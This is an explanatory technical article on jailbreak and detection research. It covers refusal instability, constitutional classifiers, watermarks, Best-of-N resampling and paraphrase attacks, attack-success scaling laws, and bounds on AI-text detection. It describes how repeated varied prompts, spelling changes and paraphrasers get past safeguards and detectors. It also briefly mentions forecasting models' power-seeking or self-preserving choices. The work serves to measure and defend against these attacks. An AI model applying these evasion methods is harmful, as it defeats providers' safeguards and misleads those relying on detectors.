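# Cheap resampling and paraphrase attacks on language-model safeguards

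## How safeguards and text detectors work, and what a cheap variation is

Language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that run them try to stop them from giving certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons or breaking into computer networks. A safeguard is any measure with that aim, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the forbidden help anyway. Even when a model is allowed to write a text, teachers, editors and regulators may want to know whether a machine wrote it, and AI-text detectors and watermarks are meant to tell them. Safeguards and detectors are both weak against someone who changes the wording slightly after a failure and tries again, and a program can automate this.

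### Random choice and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that sampling is why the same question can get different answers. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, so one unlikely pick near the start can lead to a very different answer.

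Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. Suppose only two opening tokens are possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. The probabilities become 75% and 25% at T = 2, and about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which should remove chance, but Thinking Machines notes that commercial services still return different answers to the same prompt at that setting.

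### Refusal training

Refusal training is the safeguard inside the model. The developer rewards the model during training for declining harmful requests. After a request for a weapon recipe, for example, tokens that begin a refusal become very likely, while tokens that begin a helpful answer become unlikely but still possible. The model can therefore refuse a request in one sampled response and answer it in the next.

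Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between refusing and answering. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model acted as judge and sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests did not get the same label every time. Between seeds at the same temperature, 12–24% changed label at temperature 1 and 5–12% at temperature 0, though some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge labelling inconsistently.

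These numbers sound worse than they are, partly because a slip from refusal to a partial answer counts the same as a slip to full compliance. Also, in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen examined most closely, the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. About 89% of those requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

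Much depends on the first few words of an answer. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals by the open model Qwen2.5 began with the same four words. At temperature 2, well above ordinary settings, 43% of the answers to normally refused requests departed from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began like any known refusal. An answer with an unusual opening is not necessarily harmful, however. When the models had given a harmless answer at temperature 0, only 0.7–1.4% of the answers at temperature 2 were harmful. The models had not refused these requests in the first place, so the result doesn't show how often a lost refusal leads to an answer that really helps with the request.

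The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. If p is small but not zero, someone who resends the request many times can still have a large chance of succeeding at least once.

### Classifiers around the model

A safeguard classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that scores text for harm. An input classifier screens the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier screens the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the design on which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, based its later systems. They listed permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, had a model without refusal training generate example requests and answers of both kinds, and trained the classifiers on those examples. Their output classifier estimates, at every token the main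 model produces, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold.

To see what each layer contributes, Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from people who had spent weeks trying to break the system and replayed it against weaker versions. A model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training would stop far more plain harmful requests, but the testers had written these prompts to get past safeguards, often by softening the question. Against people who are actively trying, the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers from this 2024 model.

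Screening the request and the answer separately can miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. If the model writes its answer in agreed code words, for example, an output classifier that sees only the answer may not flag it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, fixed much of this weakness in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that scores the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, their deployed version first runs a very lightweight check on the main model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

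After a classifier fires, the system can block the answer or hand the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists classifiers as one layer of protection, alongside refusal training and later analysis of misuse patterns. That analysis makes account-level monitoring possible, in which a user is judged by the pattern of many requests instead of by each request alone.

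### Detectors and watermarks

An AI-text detector works only from the text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes two families of detector, a division that is still useful. Statistical detectors rely on language models' tendency to choose probable words. One of them, DetectGPT (2023), made small changes to a passage and used a language model to check whether the original was clearly more probable than the altered copies. If it was, a machine had probably written the passage. Trained detectors learn to tell human from machine text using large collections of both. They can pick up habits of phrasing, such as current models' frequent use of the word "quietly", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

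A watermark needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Many word choices barely affect a sentence's meaning, such as whether a cold day is "grey" or "overcast". The model normally makes these choices using a random number. In the scheme that Anthropic describes, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, it instead uses a secret key combined with the few preceding words, and readers don't notice the difference. Someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would produce more often than chance would explain. Other watermarks slightly raise the probabilities of words in a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary.

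Short passages, computer code and factual statements where only one word is right leave less room for a watermark. Watermarking is now common. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nineteen Claude models that carry a text watermark, but notes that six older ones may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the temperature. It also warns that heavy editing or paraphrase can leave a text with no detectable mark.

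A paraphraser is a model that rewrites a text in other words while keeping its meaning. This changes the word choices that detectors and watermark checks measure. Krishna and colleagues point out that to evade a watermark check, the paraphraser must be a different model from the watermarked one, or the new version will carry a watermark too.

### Thresholds, false positives and base rates

Classifiers, detectors and watermark checks each produce a score, and the system acts when that score is above a threshold someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more harmless requests or human-written texts. The share of those requests or texts that are flagged is the false-positive rate.

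Two systems that Sharma and colleagues built show how much the choice matters. The first, a prototype tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for any company to offer it to customers. A later version focused on chemical weapons had a longer list of permitted topics, more varied training data and new thresholds, and it added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On live traffic in December 2025, their final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of requests were wrongly flagged.

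Even a rate this low produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Say that one request in 100,000 is harmful, that the classifier catches 90% of those, and that its false-positive rate is 0.1%. Ten million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 90. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000 harmless requests. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. In general, if b is the share of harmful requests, s the share of them that the classifier catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). With b and s as above:

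| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged, per 10 million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 47% |

An operator in the second or third row cannot reasonably ban an account over a single flag. Repeated flags are better evidence, but innocent users can also be flagged repeatedly. A toxicology student, for example, may trigger the same classifier every evening.

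The operator can also decide to accept many false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifiers fired in under 5% of sessions at launch, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can hold many requests and these classifiers cover several fields, but the setting is much more cautious. Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these blocks by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to separate harmless biology from risky biology more finely, which is slower than moving a threshold but does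 not simply exchange one kind of error for the other.

For text detectors, the base rate is usually much higher, and each mistake affects a named person. Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 70% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 70 machine-written essays and 9 human-written ones. If light rewording lowers the catch rate to 5%, it flags only 5 machine-written essays but still flags 9 human-written ones, so most of the accused students are innocent. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Krishna and colleagues held the false-positive rate at 1% in their main comparisons, and thought even that was too high for real use. On one set of GPT-3.5 texts, they found that DetectGPT caught none at a false-positive rate of 1% and 26.5% at a rate of 20%.

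### Signatures and variations

A signature is a rule that matches the form of a known attack, such as a mail filter's rule to delete every message containing "free money". A variation changes the attack's form but keeps its purpose. Writing "fr3e money" instead gets the message past this filter with no extra work for the sender.

Trained classifiers are harder to fool than a list of phrases because they generalise to some forms they were not trained on. To encourage this, Sharma and colleagues translated, paraphrased and disguised their training examples. They tested the later version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The system refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. This is good evidence that the classifiers had learned more than the signatures of known attacks. However, the test set was fixed in advance, whereas an attacker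 can see which attempts fail and adjust.

The easiest variation is to send the same request again and rely on the randomness of sampling to produce a different answer. Changing the spelling or capitalization takes one line of code, and a paraphrase takes one call to another model. Best-of-N sampling sends up to N varied copies of a request and keeps the first answer that succeeds. A more complex program can use each refusal to guide the next attempt.

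Some variations also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker would get less useful answers even if the attempt itself took no effort, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find others that do less damage. It is an open question how well a safeguard holds up when a program can try thousands of variations unattended, each of which takes almost no effort to make and leaves the answer useful.

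### Three goals that people confuse

The answer depends on the attacker's goal. The smallest goal is to get one harmful response to one request. The per-attempt probability p describes this case, and repetition suits it well because the attacker needs only one success. How much harm follows depends on the request. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores breadth separately, and a technique that works on only one software flaw gets a zero for breadth.

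A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on it because an untrained person attempting a long technical process needs detailed help at nearly every step and cannot check whether the help is right. In their deliberately simple model, such a person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Retrying weakens the assumption behind that figure, because someone who resends every question until an answer comes back might collect all ten without a universal jailbreak. They would still not know which of the ten were wrong.

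Passing machine-written text off as human differs from jailbreaking a model. The request may be harmless, so there is no refusal to overcome, and the attacker only needs to change text they already have. But they may not be able to tell whether the changes worked. A jailbreaker sees a refusal immediately, while someone rewording an essay can't tell whether it will pass until somebody runs a detector on it. OpenAI put its 2023 detector on a public web page, where anyone could test a draft. Anthropic says it limits access to the detector for Claude's watermark to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions. Without access to the detector, a student has to guess how much rewording is enough, instead of testing each version until one passes.

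## Theory: why success grows with the number of attempts

### One request, many attempts

Suppose an attacker sends altered copies of one request, each copy has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has an independent probability p = 1% of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts, 95% after 300 and 99.996% after 1,000. When p is small, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to have an even chance of at least one success and about 3/p to have a 95% chance. A program that sends a request 3,000 times therefore has about a 95% chance of getting an answer from a model that refuses it 999 times in 1,000, even though that model would seem safe to almost anyone who asked once.

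If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. At p = 1%, it halves every 69 attempts.

### Why the average falls more slowly

Safety researchers usually test a whole set of requests and report ASR@N, the share for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If every request had the same per-attempt success probability p, the share with no successful attempt would also fall exponentially as N grows. In several experiments, that share instead fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to N^(−a) for some positive a. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share by the same factor, 10^a, which is a much slower decline than an exponential one.

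*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by reanalysing two earlier sets of results. In one, small open models attempted 128 maths problems many times. In the other, a program made Best-of-N attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B, all models from 2024 or earlier, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only when the results were averaged across problems or requests.

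This pattern appears because requests differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After 1,000 attempts, a request with p = 1% has a 0.004% chance of still being unbroken, while a request with p = 0.01% has a 90% chance. After N attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with p below about 1/N. How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many requests have a very small p.

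Schaeffer and colleagues made this exact in two theorems. The first gives a condition that is enough to produce a power law. If the density of p across requests is close to C p^(a−1) near zero, for some positive constants C and a, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C Γ(a) N^(−a).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The left-hand side almost equals the failure rate once ASR@N is close to 100%. Conversely, by the second theorem, if −log(ASR@N) ≈ A N^(−a) for large N, then under mild conditions the density of p near zero must be close to [A/Γ(a)] p^(a−1).

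When a = 1, the requests' per-attempt success rates are spread evenly near zero, and failure falls as 1/N. When a is below 1, the rates are concentrated towards zero, and failure falls more slowly. If too few requests have rates near zero, failure does not follow a power law. This explains why Llama 3 8B is an exception in the data. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the number of attempts allowed, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

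The power law thus depends partly on the test set, and a different set of requests could give the same model a different curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the power law turns up so often because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to pursue a pattern when it is neat.

### The Beta model

Forecasting ASR@N takes a specific distribution for p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The parameter a controls how heavily requests pile up near zero, and b how quickly they thin out towards one. The average p, which is also ASR@1, is a/(a + b). Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the exact failure rate:

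1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b+N)/Γ(a+b+N)].

For large N the second factor is close to N^(−a), so

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] N^(−a).

With a = 0.4 and b = 4, the values Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158. The approximate failure rate after 100 attempts is therefore 1.69 × 0.158, or 27%, so ASR@100 is about 73%. The approximation is inaccurate for very few attempts (at N = 1 it gives a failure rate of 169%), so the table uses the exact formula. The last column shows a set of equally hard requests with the same average.

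| Attempts per request | ASR when p varies (a = 0.4, b = 4) | ASR when every request has p = 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.99% |

These two sets look the same in a test with one attempt per request, but an attacker needs 49 attempts per request to break 99% of the uniform set and about 370,000 to break 99% of the varied one. In the varied set, 30% of requests have p below 1%, 12% have p below 0.1% and 5% have p below 0.01%. Roughly the same shares of requests remain unbroken after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, respectively.

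To estimate a and b for a real model, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request, count the successes, and choose the values that make those counts most likely. In their simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request pinned down the parameters almost as well as 1,000. Adding more requests kept improving the estimates. They then start from the measured ASR@n and extend the curve:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

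They tested this on HarmBench with all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They forecast ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. That figure matches the abstract and the twelve results, but the paper's introduction gives 1.25.

A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's measured success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets p = 0, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. In the Beta model, some of those requests have a small but nonzero p and will succeed later.

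The curves also show that an attack with a lower success rate on the first attempt can be more dangerous when a program repeats it. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals initially succeeded less often than a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model, according to one of the judges.

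### What a defence does to the curve

If the failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts N, its graph on log-log axes is a straight line with slope −a. The constant in front of N^(−a) sets the line's height. Safeguards can change the height, the slope or both.

Suppose a new safeguard divides every p by 10. For small p, (1 − p/10)^(10N) is almost the same as (1 − p)^N, so an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts succeeds about as often as before. In the example with a = 0.4 and b = 4, ASR@1 drops from 9.1% to 0.9%, which would look like a major improvement in a single-attempt test. But ASR@1000 drops only from 89% to about 74%, and with 10,000 attempts the success rate is back to 89%. The line moves up by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and its slope stays the same.

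Making the line flatter requires a safeguard that cuts small values of p by a larger factor than big ones. Suppose an attack must pass two independent barriers, each of which lets a given request through with the same probability p. The combined chance is p². A request with p = 10% becomes ten times less likely to succeed, while one with p = 0.1% becomes a thousand times less likely, and the exponent a halves. In the same example, ASR@1 is 2.4%, worse than the 0.9% from the uniform tenfold cut. But ASR@1000 is about 57% instead of 74%, and getting back to 89% takes about 1.2 million attempts. A single-attempt test would therefore rank the two barriers below the uniform cut, even though they protect better against persistent attackers.

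Real barriers are rarely independent, since wording that makes a request look innocent may get it past both. The calculation gives the best case for this kind of layering, and the gain shrinks as the two barriers miss more of the same attacks.

A smaller a is good for the defender, because failure then falls more slowly. Feng and colleagues describe it the other way round at one point, but their own formula shows otherwise. The number of attempts needed to reach a target ASR of t is about

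[Γ(a+b) / ((1 − t) Γ(b))]^(1/a),

and the power 1/a grows as a shrinks. For three combinations of attack, model and judge, they estimated the attempts needed for 95% success from 200 attempts per request. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers 484, 320 and 223.

### Zero or very small

In the Beta model, attacks on every request eventually succeed. If a share u of requests instead has p = 0, ASR@N cannot exceed 1 − u, however many attempts the attacker makes. Feng and colleagues add this case in an appendix and suggest that it could arise from hard refusals, safety filters or restrictions on what the model can write.

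Refusal training alone makes harmful answers improbable, but is unlikely to reduce their probability to zero. Software that discards improbable tokens could do so for one exact prompt, but the attacker can change the prompt. An output classifier could block a particular answer every time if it recognised every version of that answer.

Repeated testing cannot confirm that a safeguard has reduced p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, to zero. If n attempts at a request all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.03% after 10,000 failures. If p is 0.01%, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts all fail, but an attacker who made 100,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

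The same problem affects the whole curve. In the example with a = 0.4 and b = 4, about 7 of 159 requests would still be unbroken after 10,000 attempts each, although none has p = 0. A tester could equally well conclude that the curve has a ceiling near 96%. Both explanations fit the data so far nearly equally well, but their forecasts differ. After a million attempts per request, the Beta model predicts an ASR of 99.3%, while the ceiling model still predicts about 96%.

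Schaeffer and colleagues face this limit in their own forecasts. They cannot measure values of p below 1/n, where n is the number of samples per request, but they can count how many requests fall in that range. They then choose a distribution that puts the same share of requests there. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error that came from fitting a line to the average curve. The assumed distribution still determines how p is spread within the unmeasured range. Anyone who claims that a request can never succeed needs an argument about how the safeguard works, because a longer run of failures only lowers the upper limit on p.

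### Does the power law hold?

Two papers from 2026 dispute the power law at large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain harmful requests with requests that carried an added adversarial string, the kind of text that a search program finds to weaken refusals. They call this prompt injection. For the plain requests, the failure rate followed a power law. With the strings added, it fell faster, as a power law multiplied by an exponential:

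1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−a) e^(−mN).

The proposed explanation is that the string raises p even for the safest requests, so that no request has p near zero. If the lowest p in the population is 1%, the exponential factor is 0.99^N. That is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000, so it soon dominates the power law. The size of the departure from the power law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model. Under attack, the small Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from the power law, while a stronger model, referred to in the paper as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it.

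Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September, rejects both the fixed exponent and this reading of the exponential. Biroli's model borrows from the physics of particles crossing barriers. The chance that a given altered copy of a request gets a harmful answer is

p = exp(−A − V/T),

capped at 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request and is the same for all its copies. V is an extra barrier that changes at random from copy to copy, and T is the sampling temperature. With A = 2, V = 1 and T = 1, p is e^(−3), or 5%. No copy of that request can do better than e^(−2), or 14%, however lucky the alteration.

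Five numbers describe a model under a given attack: the mean and spread of A across requests, the mean and spread of a quantity that controls how large V tends to be for each request, and the correlation between that quantity and A. It follows that the logarithm of a request's average p roughly follows a bell curve. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, the typical p was about 1.2%, with two-thirds of requests between 0.2% and 7%. For the version without chat and safety training, it was about 49% under the same attack.

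A bell curve on the logarithmic scale has fewer extremely small values of p than any power law. So as N grows, the unbroken requests run out faster and the line steepens. Biroli measured this on 400 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. The local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred, without levelling off.

Biroli fitted the five-number model using up to 100 altered copies per request, then predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000. On two small Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model fitted on the same copies. The five-number model also did better on requests left out of the fit. Biroli then used data at T = 1 to predict results at four new temperatures. The error was between an eighth and a quarter of that of a version in which temperature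 affected both barriers.

This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, at least for these models and attacks. Feng and colleagues' results also point to a steepening curve, since nine of their twelve forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low. Over short ranges, the two laws differ little in practice. On the smaller Qwen model they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point fewer than one request in 1,000 had yet to succeed. But when someone extrapolates a hundredfold from a small test, a fixed exponent makes the model look safer than it is.

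Biroli argues that the curve becomes exponential because the benchmark is finite. The average failure rate over a finite set of requests is a sum of finitely many exponentials, and once N is large enough, the hardest request dominates the sum and the curve becomes a plain exponential. This will happen on any finite benchmark where every p is above zero, whatever the wider population of requests looks like. Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the exponential began later in larger subsets, although the model and the attack stayed the same.

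That does not rule out the explanation from Halder and colleagues. A strong adversarial string raises the lowest p on the benchmark, so both explanations predict that the exponential will begin earlier under attack. They differ on what would happen with an unlimited supply of requests. Biroli tested random noise and random spelling changes, not optimised strings, so repeating the injection attack on much larger sets and checking whether the crossover moves would decide between them.

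The judge's errors can also produce a false exponential. If a judge wrongly flags a share e of harmless answers, a request that the model never answers harmfully will still appear to break within N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − e)^N. With e = 0.1%, that is 63% after 1,000 attempts. Biroli had a person check 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model without seeing the judges' labels. The person found that 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Under the main judge, each of the 400 requests broke at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts, and the curve became exponential after roughly 100 attempts. Under the stricter judge, five requests never broke, and the curve had not become exponential after 10,000 attempts. Measuring ASR@N at large N therefore requires a judge with a false-positive rate well below 1/N. Otherwise, the curve will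 mostly reflect the judge's errors.

### Rare failures across many different requests

So far the attacker has repeated one request. A company that runs a model faces a different problem, because it receives a huge number of different requests and may care whether any of them produces a harmful answer. If request i has success probability p_i and each request arrives once, the chance of at least one failure is

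1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

If each of a million requests has a probability p = 0.0001% of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though no single request looks dangerous. When one failure anywhere is enough, the requests with the largest p matter most, whereas the time an attacker needs to break every request on a list is determined mainly by those with the smallest p.

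In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast those largest values from a small test. For each of several hundred or thousand requests, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be far too small to detect from a single answer. They then estimate Q(n), the value that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that −log Q(n) falls as a power law in n. They fit this power law to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

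Suppose the one-in-100 request has p = 10^(−6) and the one-in-1,000 request has p = 10^(−4). The tenfold increase in n has shrunk the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, p rises to about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the one-in-10,000 request and to about 7% for the one-in-a-million request. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no failures.

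The main experiments, on Claude models from 2024, used up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. When Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Their method fitted only the top ten requests. An alternative that fitted a bell curve to a transformed version of p for all the requests did worse, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, against 34% for theirs. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller test that sampled full answers and searched them for key terms also gave accurate forecasts.

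They also tested requests that involved no attacker. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give a model for uses such as sales or medicine, and forecast how likely the model was to pick power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. A model may behave differently as an agent than it does in multiple-choice questions, so this result is better evidence for the forecasting method than for any estimate of real misbehaviour.

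The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, but a popular service handles billions. Longer extrapolations assume that the straight-line trend continues. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, which is reasonable for ordinary use over a short period but a poor assumption for attackers, who change what they send when something fails.

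### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N requires every attempt to be an independent draw with the same p. Resending one exact prompt often violates this, because some altered copies work better than others and every answer to a copy depends on how well that copy works. Suppose half of all copies can never succeed and the other half succeed 20% of the time, for an average p of 10%. Ten new copies with one answer each give a 65% chance of at least one success, but ten answers to a single copy give only 45%. Biroli proves that, for a fixed total number of answers, using a new copy for each is never worse on average. The loss from reusing a copy can be extreme at temperature 0, because the repeated answers may be almost identical.

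Attackers who learn from their failures violate the assumption in the opposite direction. A program that keeps the most promising wording and alters it further can raise p over successive attempts, so a curve measured with random alterations will underestimate the program's success rate. Biroli excludes such attacks from the model, and Jones and colleagues tested only requests written in advance. A low ASR@10,000 under random changes is therefore weak evidence that a search program would also rarely succeed within 10,000 attempts.

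The provider can also close accounts after failed attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to closure with probability c. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is about p/(p + c), however many attempts the attacker planned. With p = 0.1% and c = 1%, that chance is 9%, whereas 3,000 attempts without monitoring would give a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can open new accounts needs about eleven on average to succeed, so the price and supply of accounts can matter more than the price of attempts.

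## Theory: limits on detectors, watermarks and filters

The formulas for repeated attempts take the per-attempt success probability p as given. Separate theoretical work studies how low a defender could push p, and whether any detector, watermark or filter can catch everything it is meant to catch. Most of the results are negative, but they rest on assumptions, several of which researchers dispute.

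### The best possible detector

The total variation distance (TV) between human and model text measures how much their probability distributions differ. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that people produce the text and the probability that the model does. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

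In a simple example, only three texts are possible. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model writes them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences, (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. A detector that flags only the first text catches 70% of the model's output and wrongly flags 50% of the human output, a gap of 0.2. No detector can achieve a larger gap, because the catch rate can never exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV.

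AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

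AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

In the proof, the limit on AUROC is the area under the curve that gives the highest catch rate TV allows at each false-positive rate, capped at 100%. With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best detector reaches this limit exactly for some pairs of sources. For others it does worse, but its AUROC is always at least 1/2 + TV/2, or 0.60 here.

The limit is stricter when a detector must rarely mistake human text for machine text. If the total variation distance (TV) between the two is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

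The inequality holds for any two sources, but the prediction that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with tests on small networks trained on an artificial language and on four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. In both tests, larger models came closer to their training text. But those models only imitated text, whereas developers now train chat models to give helpful answers, which can leave recognisable habits of phrasing. TV may therefore be large for unedited chatbot text. The bound matters most when someone deliberately reduces TV, for instance with a paraphraser that writes like a person.

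Human writing also has no single distribution. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, from 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. In the other, researchers built detectors for a single graduate admissions exam that separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. Both results can be right, because the total variation distance between human and model text depends on which writers and which model are compared. If a model writes much like one group of students, a detector must either miss much of the model's text or wrongly flag many of those students' essays.

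*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that the earlier theorems assume the distributions are known. A teacher with one essay and no earlier writing by the student has much less information than the ideal detector in the proof.

### What longer texts can restore

The main reply to the bound is that a detector can collect more evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that if a detector sees n independent samples, either all human or all machine-written, the TV between the two cases approaches 1 as n grows, unless human and machine text have identical distributions. Detection therefore becomes nearly perfect with enough samples. The number needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one sample.

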